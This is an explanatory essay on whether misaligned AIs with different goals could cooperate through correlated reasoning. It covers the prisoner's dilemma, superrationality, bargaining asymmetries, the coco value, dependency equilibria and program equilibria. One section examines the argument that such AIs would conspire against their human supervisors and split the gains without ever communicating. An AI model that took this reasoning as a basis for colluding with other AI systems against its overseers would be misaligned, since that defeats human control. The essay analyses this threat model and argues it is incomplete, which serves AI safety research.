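# Bargaining Among Misaligned AIs with Correlated Decisions

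## What does it settle if AIs know that they reason alike?

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would not endorse. Several misaligned AIs could exist at once, and they might not want the same things. AI safety researchers therefore ask whether they would compete, perhaps betraying one another to the humans in charge, or join forces.

One argument for expecting misaligned AIs to cooperate comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among its options. According to this argument, AIs that know they reason alike can cooperate without talking, because when one concludes that it should cooperate, it can infer that the others have concluded the same. The argument works well in some situations. But AIs with different goals also have to decide who gets what, and it is much less clear that reasoning alike helps them do that.

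### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard setting for the argument is a game in which two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Let the payoffs be as follows, with A's payoff first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **A defects** | 12, 0 | 4, 4 |

A gets more by defecting, whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 12 instead of 10, and if B defects, A gets 4 instead of 0. B faces the same choice, so both defect and get 4 each, when they could have had 10 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners in separate cells, each deciding whether to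 confess.

Game theorists describe the trouble with two terms. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can improve it for one party without making another worse off. Mutual defection fails this test, since mutual cooperation is better for both. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own while the others keep theirs. Mutual defection passes this test, because a player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 4 to 0. No other outcome passes it. The players' only equilibrium is thus the one outcome of the four that is not Pareto-optimal. (The two lopsided outcomes are Pareto-optimal, oddly enough, because any change would cost the lone defector some of its 12. The term has nothing to do with fairness.)

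### Hofstadter's letter

The AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter thought that sufficiently rational players would escape mutual defection. In a 1983 column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985), he described a letter he had sent to twenty friends. Each friend was to reply with C (cooperate) or D (defect), and that reply would count as a move against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would earn $3 each, and two defectors $1 each. If only one defected, the defector would earn $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each friend would therefore collect $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

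Hofstadter argued that if reasoning leads to an answer at all, it leads everybody to the same answer, just as two schoolchildren who have never met will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. A rational player who sees this knows that either all rational players will choose C or all will choose D. Each prefers the $57 they get if all choose C to the $19 they get if all choose D, so each chooses C. Hofstadter called players who reason this way, and who rely on one another to do so, superrational. Superrationality is the idea that agents who know they reason alike should choose the option that is best if all choose the same.

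Hofstadter's friends were not persuaded. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, which paid the defectors $43 each and the cooperators $15. Even the six are weak support for his argument, since one had flipped a coin and another did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. Sidney Nagel, a physicist, wanted to cooperate but could not justify it, because his choice would not affect anyone else's. Hofstadter agreed that it would not, but he thought a choice is still relevant if the chooser can learn something from it about what the others will do. He also conceded that anyone who thinks their decision is independent of the others' should defect.

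### How much alike is enough?

Exact agreement between the players is more than the argument needs. Suppose A believes that B's choice will match its own with probability *m*, whichever way A chooses. If A cooperates, it gets 10 when B matches and 0 when B does not. If A defects, it gets 4 when B matches and 12 when B does not. The expected payoffs are:

- cooperating: 10*m* + 0(1 − *m*) = 10*m*
- defecting: 4*m* + 12(1 − *m*) = 12 − 8*m*

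Cooperating is better when 10*m* exceeds 12 − 8*m*, that is, when *m* is greater than 2/3. At *m* = 0.8, cooperating yields 8 and defecting yields 5.6. At *m* = 0.6, cooperating yields 6 and defecting yields 7.2.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. With Hofstadter's dollar amounts and two players, it is a little higher, at 5/7. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a version in which two cooperators get $1,000,000 each, two defectors get $1,000 each, and a lone defector gets $1,001,000 while the cooperator gets nothing. In that version, a match probability just above one half is enough, because the players gain so much from cooperating together and so little from defecting.

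*m* measures decision correlation, not trust. Two agents' decisions are correlated when one agent's choice is evidence about the other's because both choose by similar reasoning. If B cooperates nine times out of ten no matter what A does, A expects 9 from cooperating and 11.2 from defecting, so A does better by defecting even though B is likely to cooperate. To have a reason to cooperate, A needs a partner who is much more likely to cooperate if A cooperates than if A defects.

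The clearest cases of AIs that reason alike are copies. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld starts with a game among exact copies of one person, who must choose alike if they decide deterministically. He then introduces small differences, such as one copy having forgotten a childhood memory or another being better at basketball. He argues that the correlation stays strong as long as such differences don't affect the reasoning itself. Instances of a single AI model are a natural approximation to this case. AIs from different developers are further from it, and we can't infer how much further just from the fact that both are intelligent.

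Information about the other players can also remove the correlation. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker with an almost flawless record of prediction tells a player that 18 of the other 19 participants will defect. The player's own choice then gives her almost no further evidence about theirs, so she loses her reason to cooperate. Oesterheld thinks people on Earth are usually in this position, because they generally have better evidence about what others will do than their own decisions provide. He therefore applied superrationality to agents in distant parts of the universe, where no such evidence is available, and expected little from it on Earth.

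### Who accepts the argument?

Decision theorists disagree about whether the calculation with *m* is right. Followers of evidential decision theory accept it. They choose the act they would be most pleased to learn they had performed, and learning that one has cooperated is evidence that a similar partner will cooperate too. Followers of functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, reach the same answer for a different reason. They regard a choice as the output of a decision procedure and ask which output would be best, given that a twin is running the same procedure. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) summarizes this as choosing the way you would like every instance of your decision function to behave. The twin can also be imperfect. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) includes a case with a correlation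 of 80%, in which an agent that supposes it will cooperate expects its opponent to cooperate with probability 0.8.

Causal decision theorists reject the calculation. They count only what an act brings about, and A's act does not bring about B's, so they hold the probability *p* that B cooperates fixed when comparing A's options. Cooperating then yields 10*p* and defecting yields 4 + 8*p*, which is larger by at least 2. Two identical causal decision theorists will therefore defect against each other, even when they know they are identical.

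This position has support among philosophers. Oesterheld, who rejects it, cites a survey in which about 30% of professional philosophers gave the causal answer to Newcomb's problem and about 20% gave the other. The problem is a puzzle about a reliable predictor, and it raises the same issue. But AIs might not need to settle the matter to cooperate. The forum post *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that a causal decision theorist that can read its opponent's source code can commit to cooperate if the two programs are the same and to defect otherwise. If two identical programs make this commitment, they cooperate, and each has an ordinary causal reason to do so.

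### Collective action and bargaining

If the AIs do get past the prisoner's dilemma, by whichever route, they have solved a collective action problem, in which all parties prefer the same joint outcome but each is tempted not to do its part. Mutual cooperation is the only outcome that both players in the prisoner's dilemma prefer to mutual defection, so they agree on which outcome to aim for together. They lack only a reason to expect the other to cooperate, and decision correlation gives them one.

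The same reason helps in an easier game, the stag hunt. Two hunters who go after a stag together get 4 each. A hunter who goes after hares gets 3 either way, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Hunting stag together and hunting hares separately are both Nash equilibria, so the players face a question of equilibrium selection, which is the question of which equilibrium they will reach. Having several equilibria is not a great obstacle when all players prefer the same one, and here both prefer hunting stag together. A hunter who thinks the other is more than 3/4 likely to do the same should hunt stag.

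In a bargaining problem, several outcomes are better for everyone than no deal, but the parties rank those outcomes differently. A small example from game theory is Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to go to a concert together. In the version in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), if both go to Bach, the first person gets 3 and the second gets 2. If both go to Stravinsky, the first gets 2 and the second gets 3. If they go to different concerts, neither gets anything. Both outcomes in which they go together are Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria.

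Even if the two concertgoers know that they reason exactly alike, they can end up in different halls. If their shared reasoning tells them to insist on the concert they each prefer, they go to separate halls. If it tells them to give way, each goes to the concert the other prefers, and they are still apart. Perfect matching was worth 10 to each player in the prisoner's dilemma, but in this game it can be worth 0. The concertgoers can't apply the instruction to choose what is best if all choose the same until they know what "the same" refers to.

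In this particular case, the two can toss a coin that both of them see, which gives each an expected payoff of 2.5. Stastny and colleagues regard this as the most reasonable way to coordinate, which seems right, but it is obviously reasonable only because the two sets of payoffs mirror each other. Oesterheld said in an interview on the podcast AXRP that symmetry makes the good outcome of the prisoner's dilemma the natural one to aim for, whereas a less symmetric game may have many equilibria that are good for different players, even if the players can enforce whatever they agree on.

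Part of the confusion comes from the word "cooperate", which names a specific move in the prisoner's dilemma. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) observes that when there are many ways to share a surplus, it is often not obvious what would count as cooperation or defection. If one AI demands 60% of the gains and another demands 70%, each is offering to cooperate on its own terms. Both may be sincere, but no deal can meet both demands.

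Greater capability plausibly helps AIs solve collective action problems, since they want the same outcome and can use their growing abilities to reach it, for example by building better means of commitment. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* accepts this but denies that it carries over to bargaining, where the obstacle is another AI that may be growing more capable too. Superrationality does not remove the obstacle either. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies agents who cooperate purely because their decisions are correlated, and finds that they still face a bargaining problem when choosing a compromise.

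### The claim that misaligned AIs would unite

This bears on the claim that misaligned AIs with different goals would act together against humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-author of functional decision theory, has argued that people cannot make themselves safe just by creating many equally powerful AIs with different goals. According to the blog Bayesian Investor, one of his worries is that such AIs would cooperate well enough to function as a single one. The forum post *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes how this might happen among superintelligent AIs whose human supervisors have placed them in a prisoner's dilemma. Each AI knows how the others think, so it knows that if it decides to conspire against the humans and afterwards to "honestly divide the gains", every other AI will decide the same, and the conspiracy forms without any discussion.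 The decision to conspire may well be a collective action problem, if every AI prefers a successful revolt to continued human control, and then correlated reasoning could be enough to settle it. Dividing the gains, however, is a bargaining problem. An honest AI will keep to a division it has already accepted, but AIs that want different things from the same resources can all be honest and still expect different shares. An AI deciding whether to join has to know roughly what it would get, so the case for such an alliance is incomplete until someone explains how AIs that have never communicated would arrive at the same split.

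## Why does the argument stop working when the players differ?

A superrational agent chooses the action that would be best if every agent chose the same. This rule gives an answer only if the agents can tell which of their choices count as the same and agree on which shared choice is best. Both conditions hold in the prisoner's dilemma because the two players are interchangeable. Changing just one cell of the payoff table can make the players disagree about which shared choice is best.

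### A lopsided dilemma

Suppose Alice and Bob play the earlier game, except that mutual cooperation now pays Alice 2 and Bob 18 instead of 10 each. Alice's payoffs come first:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 2, 18 | 0, 12 |
| **Alice defects** | 12, 0 | 4, 4 |

(Strictly speaking, this is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, since Bob does better by cooperating if Alice cooperates. But Alice gets more by defecting whatever Bob does, so mutual defection is still the only Nash equilibrium.)

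Mutual cooperation still produces the largest total, but perfect correlation now gives Alice a reason to defect. If she is certain that Bob will choose as she does, she expects 2 from cooperating and 4 from defecting, so she defects. Bob gets 18 if they both cooperate and 4 if they both defect, so he wants them both to cooperate.

Both of them can do better than 4. Suppose Bob cooperates and Alice defects with probability *q*. Their expected payoffs are:

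- Alice: 2(1 − *q*) + 12*q* = 2 + 10*q*
- Bob: 18(1 − *q*) + 0*q* = 18 − 18*q*

Alice gets more than the 4 she would get from mutual defection if *q* is above 0.2, and Bob does if *q* is below about 0.78. Between those values, any change in *q* makes one of them worse off. Alice might propose 4/7, which gives each of them about 7.7. Bob might propose 1/4, which gives her 4.5 and him 13.5, and point out that the total is larger. Symmetry made 10 each the obvious outcome in the original game, but it doesn't single out a value of *q* here because Alice and Bob are in different positions.

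A formal definition in *Superrational types* (Tohmé and Viglizzo, 2018) shows where the argument fails. When all players have the same list of actions, an action is superrationally justifiable if every player gets at least as much when all choose it as when all choose any other action. Symmetric games always have such an action, but the lopsided dilemma has none because Alice prefers that both defect and Bob prefers that both cooperate.

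Randomizing doesn't help much, although it does in some symmetric games. In Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, a person wins $1,000,000 by being the only one of *n* people to send in a letter. Nobody wins if they all act identically, but if each sends a letter with probability 1/*n*, each of 20 people has an expected payoff of about $19,000. If Alice and Bob both cooperate with one shared probability, Alice's favorite probability is 1/3 and Bob's is 1. Tohmé and Viglizzo find a similar conflict in the concert game, which they call the Battle of the Sexes and study with payoffs of 2 and 1. They give the two players' preferred probabilities as 1/3 and 2/3, but these are the worst ones for them. The best are 1 and 0, so the conclusion holds and the players are further apart than the paper suggests.

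### What counts as the same choice?

Alice and Bob at least have actions with matching names, but matching names can mislead. If the options in the concert game are "Bach" and "Stravinsky", the two people disagree about which shared choice is best. Renaming the options "my favorite" and "the other's favorite" makes the game symmetric without changing the concerts or the preferences, so a superrational answer must exist. But they end up apart if both insist or both give way, so the best they can do is for each to toss a private coin. With payoffs of 2 and 1, this is worth 0.75 to each, which is less than either would get by going along to the other's concert.

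The argument is harder to apply when the players own different things. Oesterheld imagines three people who may send each other cake but cannot talk. Player 1 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry and has one cake of each. Player 2 likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla and has three vanilla cakes. Player 3 likes both equally and has one strawberry cake. Everyone is better off if player 2 gets one strawberry cake, player 3 gets two vanilla cakes, and player 1 gets the rest. Everyone is also better off if player 2 gets both strawberry cakes and the others get two vanilla cakes each. Player 1 prefers the first arrangement and player 2 the second, and infinitely many others would also improve on the starting point. If player 1 sends strawberry to player 2, that might be evidence that player 2 is sending vanilla in return, but player 1 cannot tell how much. Oesterheld concludes that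 the probabilities of what the others send would be hard to assign even if the players had identical decision algorithms. He regards symmetry as a matter of degree, so a game in which one player gains slightly more than the others may still have an obvious answer.

Economists have tried to define sameness for people who contribute different amounts. In John Roemer's multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, each player asks what would happen if everyone multiplied their action by the same factor. *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria* (2026) defines a set of actions *x*\* as an equilibrium if *U*ᵢ(*x*\*) ≥ *U*ᵢ(*ax*\*) for every player *i* and every factor *a* ≥ 0. This is more flexible than Hofstadter's rule because the players can start from different amounts. But the result depends on how one measures an action. Suppose one AI contributes 10 units of computing power to a joint project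 and another contributes 40. If both double their contributions, they give 20 and 80. If they count only what they give beyond a baseline of 10, they double 0 and 30 instead, which brings their total contributions to 10 and 70. The larger contributor then bears the whole increase instead of four-fifths of it.

The choice of scale is a difficulty for the theory. *The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium* (2026) finds that the equilibrium is well defined once the scale is fixed, but that describing the same situation on a different scale can change it. *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (2026) finds that the choice of reference point also affects whether Kantian players can compete with players who optimize individually. An economist can simply state the scale, but AIs that have never communicated would have to arrive at the same one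 independently, even though they may gain from different ones.

Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, assumes that players would predict each other correctly whatever they chose, so his argument does not need them to be the same. The players rule out every outcome that gives anyone less than that player could guarantee alone, recompute the guarantees from the remaining outcomes, and repeat. At most one outcome survives. If one does, it is Pareto-optimal, and in symmetric games it matches Hofstadter's answer, such as mutual cooperation in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

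Fourny's method does less well on the games in this section. In the lopsided dilemma, both players can guarantee themselves 4 by defecting, and every other cell gives one of them less than 4, so the procedure stops at mutual defection. That outcome counts as Pareto-optimal only because Fourny does not allow randomizing, which rules out the better mixtures. In the concert game, adjusted slightly to remove the ties his method does not allow, no outcome survives. Once the players have ruled out going to different halls, each is guaranteed the full value of their favorite concert, and no outcome gives that to both. Fourny acknowledges that some games have no equilibrium of this kind.

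### The coco value

Players who can pay each other have a better option. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, propose a rule for two players who can make binding agreements and side payments. They call it the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. Let *A* and *B* stand for the two players' payoffs. Each can be split into two parts:

- *A* = (*A* + *B*)/2 + (*A* − *B*)/2
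- *B* = (*A* + *B*)/2 − (*A* − *B*)/2

The average, (*A* + *B*)/2, defines a team game in which the players always receive equal payoffs, so they agree on the best outcome. Half the difference, (*A* − *B*)/2, defines a zero-sum game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Zero-sum games also have a standard solution, the amount *v* that the first player can guarantee against a hostile opponent. The coco values are then:

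- first player: max (*A* + *B*)/2 + *v*
- second player: max (*A* + *B*)/2 − *v*

The players carry out the best outcome of the team game. They use the zero-sum game only to calculate who should pay whom, without actually playing it.

Kalai and Kalai illustrate the rule with two hot-dog vendors. The airport has 40 customers and the beach has 100. Vendor 1 earns $1 per hot dog and vendor 2 earns $2. If they choose the same place, they split its customers. Vendor 1's profit comes first:

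| | Vendor 2 at airport | Vendor 2 at beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendor 1 at airport** | 20, 40 | 40, 200 |
| **Vendor 1 at beach** | 100, 80 | 50, 100 |

Without a deal, both vendors go to the beach, where vendor 1 earns $50 and vendor 2 earns $100. Their average earnings are highest, at $120, when vendor 1 takes the airport and vendor 2 the beach. In the zero-sum game, both do best at the beach, where half the difference in their earnings is $25 in vendor 2's favor. Vendor 1's coco value is 120 − 25 = $95, and vendor 2's is 120 + 25 = $145. Vendor 1 earns only $40 at the airport, so vendor 2 pays it $55 to bring it up to $95. Each ends up $45 better off than if both had gone to the beach.

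The rule also settles the lopsided dilemma, provided Alice and Bob can pay each other. Their average payoff is highest when both cooperate, at 10. In the zero-sum game, both defect and neither comes out ahead, so *v* is 0. Bob therefore pays Alice 8, and each gets 10, as in the original dilemma.

Kalai and Kalai prove that their rule is the only one with a certain set of properties. For games without private information, there are five: the players reach the largest total payoff, a fixed bonus to one player stays with that player, extra options never hurt the player who gets them, adding an option that duplicates a mixture of others changes nothing, and a player who is ahead in every outcome does not end up behind. This is a stronger case than most proposed divisions have, so one might expect capable AIs to find the rule and adopt it.

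However, Kalai and Kalai give a reason for doubt with an example about two neighbors and a lawn. If one of them waters it, that neighbor gets 1 and the other gets 5. If neither does, both get nothing. Suppose only one has a working sprinkler. She would water the lawn even without payment, since 1 is better than 0, yet the coco value gives them 3 each, with the other neighbor paying her 2. Kalai and Kalai defend this split for a lawn that the neighbors share, because otherwise each would want to be the first to break their own sprinkler. But they concede that if she owns the lawn and the other neighbor just enjoys looking at it, 1 and 5 may be more reasonable. The payoffs are identical in both cases, so AIs could calculate perfectly from the same table and still disagree about which case they are in.

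### A common currency

The coco value adds the players' payoffs together, so both must be in the same unit. The vendors can use dollars, but utilities generally have no common unit, because multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten doesn't change its preferences. If we multiply Alice's payoffs in the lopsided dilemma by ten, mutual cooperation has a total of 20 + 18 = 38, while Alice defecting against a cooperating Bob has a total of 120 + 0 = 120. The rule now selects a different outcome, even though neither player's preferences have changed.

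A resource that both players value could set the exchange rate, but the formula works only if each player's utility rises in proportion to the amount they hold. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, acknowledge that the theory needs binding agreements, side payments and players who are neutral about risk. Without a transferable currency, the older bargaining solutions that agree with the coco value no longer agree with each other. The formula also covers only two players, though *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) later defined a value that equals it in the two-player case.

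Misaligned AIs with different goals might lack such a currency. Computing power might work if every AI always wants more of it. But an AI that wants something limited, such as keeping a particular machine running, may have little use for a large payment in computing power, and an AI that does want the payment can lie about how much it values it. Payment also requires enforcement. Bob owes Alice 8 only after both cooperate and he collects his 18. If he can keep all 18, Alice has no reason to cooperate.

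### How real cooperators differ

The most detailed list of differences between potential cooperators comes from the debate about Oesterheld's proposal for cooperation across the universe. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a set of notes on multiverse-wide superrationality, mentions differences in goals, biases, information and resources. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* then gives examples of what might vary from one agent to another:

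- how common its values are among superrational agents
- how much it has already invested in its current plans, and how much risk it will take
- how readily it thinks of cooperation in the first place
- how much it knows about the values of others
- how much others know about its values (simple values are easier to know about)
- how easy its values are to benefit
- how advanced its civilization is
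- what it is good at
- how strongly high-status causes attract it

Misaligned AIs would differ in several of these ways. A model that runs in millions of copies has more partners with its exact values than a prototype inside one company does. An AI with access to its rivals' training records knows more about them than they know about it.

The notes argue that such differences complicate superrational cooperation but do not rule it out. Agents in different situations may still be alike in how they choose a rule for cooperating, even if the rule tells them to do different things. On this view, agents make "the same choice" when they use the same procedure for picking a rule, which is to pick the one that produces the largest gains if everyone picks that way.

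This is probably the best reply available, but it has a weakness that the notes describe. An agent may believe it picked a rule impartially when it was actually influenced by something peculiar to its own situation. In one example, agents with popular priorities decide that a crude estimate of everyone's interests is good enough. Crude estimates favor popular priorities, so agents with unusual goals lack that motive to be careless, and the first group is wrong to expect the same rule from them. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* warns that even small asymmetries can break the link between decisions in this way. If an AI accepts a rule because it expects to do well under it, its choice is very weak evidence that an AI that expects to do badly will accept the rule too.

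## How many agreements are consistent with correlated choice?

Alice's and Bob's choices can be correlated without being the same. If Alice chooses one action, that may be evidence that Bob has chosen a different action that goes with it. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn built an equilibrium concept on this broader idea. It doesn't require us to decide first what counts as the same choice, and it allows two correlated agents to settle on a great many agreements.

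### Dependency equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, the players' choices are independent. Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, starts instead from a joint distribution *p*, which gives a probability to every combination of actions and can contain any correlation. From *p* we can calculate *p*(*b* | *a*), the probability that the second player takes action *b* if the first takes action *a*. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if each action with positive probability is best given what it implies about the other player. For a first player with payoffs *u*, this means:

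- Σ *p*(*b* | *a*) *u*(*a*, *b*) ≥ Σ *p*(*b* | *a*′) *u*(*a*′, *b*)

This must hold for every action *a* that the first player might take and every alternative *a*′, where the sums run over the second player's actions. A matching condition applies to the second player. Spohn interprets *p* as a belief about what the players will do, not as a lottery that someone carries out.

The formula fails if *a*′ has probability 0, because *p*(*b* | *a*′) would then require dividing by zero. But a player who is certain to cooperate still needs some opinion about what defecting would imply. Spohn therefore takes a sequence of distributions that approaches *p*, each giving every combination positive probability, and compares the conditional payoffs in the limit. Only one such sequence has to satisfy the inequalities.

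Mutual cooperation passes this test in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where it gives each player 10 and mutual defection gives each player 4. Suppose both players defect with a small probability ε, each of the two outcomes in which only one player defects has probability ε², and otherwise both cooperate. As ε approaches zero, the probability that the other player makes the same choice approaches 1, whichever choice a player makes. The expected payoff therefore approaches 10 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. Cooperating is better, so certain mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

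Mutual defection is one too, as is every Nash equilibrium. There are also equilibria in between, such as this one:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 7/18 | 3/18 |
| **A defects** | 3/18 | 5/18 |

If A cooperates, B cooperates with probability 7/10, so A expects 7. If A defects, B cooperates with probability 3/8, so A expects 12 × 3/8 + 4 × 5/8, which is also 7. B is in the same position, so neither player has a reason to prefer either action. Similar tables exist for every payoff between 4 and 10. Having so many equilibria does little harm in the prisoner's dilemma, because both players want the one that pays 10.

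Robert Aumann's older correlated equilibrium also uses a joint distribution but does not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A mediator draws a combination of actions and privately tells each player their part. Each player then decides whether to obey, assuming the other will. Defecting against an obedient cooperator yields 12 instead of 10, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium. Spohn's players also consider what their own disobedience would imply about the other player's choice.

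This can look like a causal loop, with each action depending on the other, and Spohn dismissed the idea as nonsense when he first had it in 1982. He later argued that the players' earlier states of mind can be a common cause of both actions. For AIs, similar training is an obvious candidate for such a cause.

### The folk theorem

Folk theorems show that almost any outcome that is good enough for everyone can be an equilibrium of a repeated game. Spohn similarly proved that when two players meet only once, any combination of actions that is at least as good for both as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Treutlein extends this to any number of players, who may be uncertain about one another's values and circumstances, so any definite combination of actions that is a Pareto improvement over a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium.

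The proof relies on the freedom to choose what an unused action would imply. Give the proposed agreement probability 1 − ε and the Nash equilibrium probability ε. As ε shrinks, a player who does their part in the agreement becomes certain that the others are doing theirs. A player who does anything else can infer that the others are playing the Nash equilibrium. No action does better against that than the player's own Nash strategy, and the agreement is at least as good. (Treutlein adds a step for actions that appear in neither the agreement nor the Nash equilibrium.)

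Each player believes that departing from the deal would be a sign that the deal has collapsed. The theorem covers so many agreements because it requires these beliefs to be consistent but doesn't require any independent reason to hold them.

In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus prove a stronger version, in which an outcome qualifies if it is at least as good for everyone as some dependency equilibrium, even one that is not a Nash equilibrium. They also show that an outcome qualifies only if each player expects at least what they could guarantee by acting alone. Exceeding this guarantee is not always enough, however. In one of their games, each player can guarantee 0, but an outcome that gives each of them 2 does not qualify.

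In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Spohn and colleagues find that every possible division can be a dependency equilibrium. A fair split qualifies if the proposer believes that an unfair proposal would probably be rejected, but different beliefs can support an unfair split in the same way.

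### The lopsided dilemma again

The theorem must be applied to the lopsided dilemma with care, because correlation doesn't help Alice and Bob if they can only cooperate or defect. Alice gets at most 2 from cooperating and at least 4 from defecting, whatever her choice implies about Bob's. She will therefore defect, and Bob's best response is to defect too, so mutual defection is the only dependency equilibrium.

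The better agreements, in which Bob cooperates and Alice defects with probability *q*, require Alice to be able to choose the probability itself. She could do this by letting a random device decide and binding herself to the result. Without that commitment, she would ignore the device whenever it came up "cooperate".

Suppose both players can choose any probability of defecting in steps of one hundredth. Mutual defection is still a Nash equilibrium, and as before, both players do at least as well as they would under it if Bob cooperates and *q* is anywhere from 0.20 to 0.77. By the folk theorem, all 58 of these agreements are dependency equilibria.

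The agreements consistent with correlated choice include the two earlier proposals: a *q* of 0.57, which gives both players about the same payoff, and a *q* of 0.25, which favors Bob. In the first equilibrium, Alice believes that choosing 0.25 would be a sign that Bob will defect. In the second, she believes the same about choosing 0.57. Each belief gives her a reason to keep to the corresponding agreement, and she can't determine which belief to hold just from knowing that her choice is correlated with Bob's.

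Wasteful agreements can satisfy the theorem too. The lopsided dilemma comes from the forum post *what should superrational players do in asymmetric games*, where a commenter suggests that Alice could cooperate 45% of the time and Bob 70%. This gives them 5.91 and 7.95, which satisfies the theorem because both get more than 4. But both would do better, getting 7 and 9, if Bob always cooperated and Alice defected half the time.

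### How large is the set?

Portakal and Sturmfels (2022), in *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria*, compare the number of solutions under the two concepts. A game with typical payoffs has only finitely many Nash equilibria. Dependency equilibria in which every combination has positive probability are solutions to a system with more unknowns than equations. With two players and two actions each, the solutions typically form a curve, and with three players they form a four-dimensional set. By the same formula, ten players with two actions each would have a set with 1,013 dimensions. (Some of these sets contain no valid probabilities. The lopsided dilemma with just two actions each is an example.)

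Allowing correlation between every pair of players may be unrealistic when only some of them are copies of one model. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) studies an intermediate equilibrium concept in which a graph specifies which players' choices may depend on one another. Such a graph can narrow the set of possible agreements, but the players would also have to agree on the graph.

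A stricter rule for unused actions also narrows the set, but less helpfully. *Dependency equilibria* (Portakal and Windisch, 2024) considers a definition under which even unused actions must have the same conditional payoff in the limit as the others. Some Nash equilibria then no longer qualify, as *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) also notes. In the concert game with payoffs of 2 and 1, the definition excludes both outcomes in which the two people are certain to go to the same concert. In the remaining equilibria, each person gets at most 1, the payoff from joining the other at the other's preferred concert.

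Some of the remaining equilibria are much worse. Suppose each person believes that whichever concert they choose, the other person will go to the opposite one. Their choices are then perfectly correlated, in that they always go to different concerts. Each expects 0 from either concert, so neither has a reason to change plans. This is also a dependency equilibrium under Spohn's original definition.

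### Programs that read each other

Many agreements are also possible between agents that can read each other's code. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept of program equilibrium in 2004. In such an equilibrium, each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one. The simplest such programs check whether the two texts are identical, as do the code-reading agents that can cooperate for ordinary causal reasons.

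Identical programs can assign different roles to the players. Suppose Alice and Bob both submit this program: "If the other program is the same as this one, Alice defects with probability 0.57 and Bob cooperates. Otherwise, defect." Each then has an expected payoff of about 7.7. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 4.

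Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem showing that such programs can support any payoffs the players could reach by randomizing independently, as long as each player gets at least as much as they could secure against a hostile opponent. In the lopsided dilemma, that amount is 4 for both, so the programs can support the same range of *q*. Agreements here depend on a fact about the programs instead of a belief about correlation, but the players still have to choose which program to submit. If Alice submits the version with 0.57 and Bob submits an otherwise identical version with 0.25, the texts don't match and both defect.

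The basic difficulty is equilibrium selection. Correlation and readable code both make agreements possible that independent players could not sustain, but neither determines which agreement the players reach. Spohn and colleagues say that their theory leaves this question open, and that it looks even more pressing for dependency equilibria than for Nash equilibria. They consider requiring players to choose a Pareto-optimal equilibrium. That would settle the prisoner's dilemma, but it would not narrow down the 58 agreements between Alice and Bob, because all of them are Pareto-optimal.

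The definition also assumes that the players already share a belief about what everyone will do. Treutlein considers this too restrictive unless something aligns their beliefs, such as repeated interaction or mutual simulation. If one concertgoer holds the beliefs that support Bach and the other holds those that support Stravinsky, each acts sensibly given those beliefs, but they end up in different halls.

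### Which comes first, the belief or the choice?

Treutlein raises a deeper problem about where these beliefs come from. In an ordinary decision, an agent can estimate what each option would lead to and then choose. For example, a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella can estimate the chance of rain because the rain doesn't depend on how she reasons about it.

Alice can't separate the two steps in this way. She wants to know what Bob will do if she chooses 0.57. Bob's reasoning and situation are similar to hers but not identical, and he is trying to work out what she will do if he cooperates. To finish her estimate, she needs to know what he will conclude, which depends partly on what she concludes.

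Exact copies in a symmetric game can avoid this problem by directly comparing the answers they could share. Alice and Bob can't do this, because knowing her own answer doesn't tell Alice what Bob's corresponding answer is.

Treutlein adds that an agent's beliefs about the other may depend on its own commitment to respond in a particular way. Suppose Alice firmly adopts 0.57 and Bob can predict this. He then gets about 7.7 by cooperating and about 7.4 by defecting, so he should cooperate, and Alice can be more confident that he will. But Bob could adopt a policy of cooperating only if Alice settles for 0.25, and if she can predict that, she has a reason to settle. Each would like to be the one whose policy the other takes as given, so the beliefs that were supposed to determine the agreement become part of what they are bargaining over.

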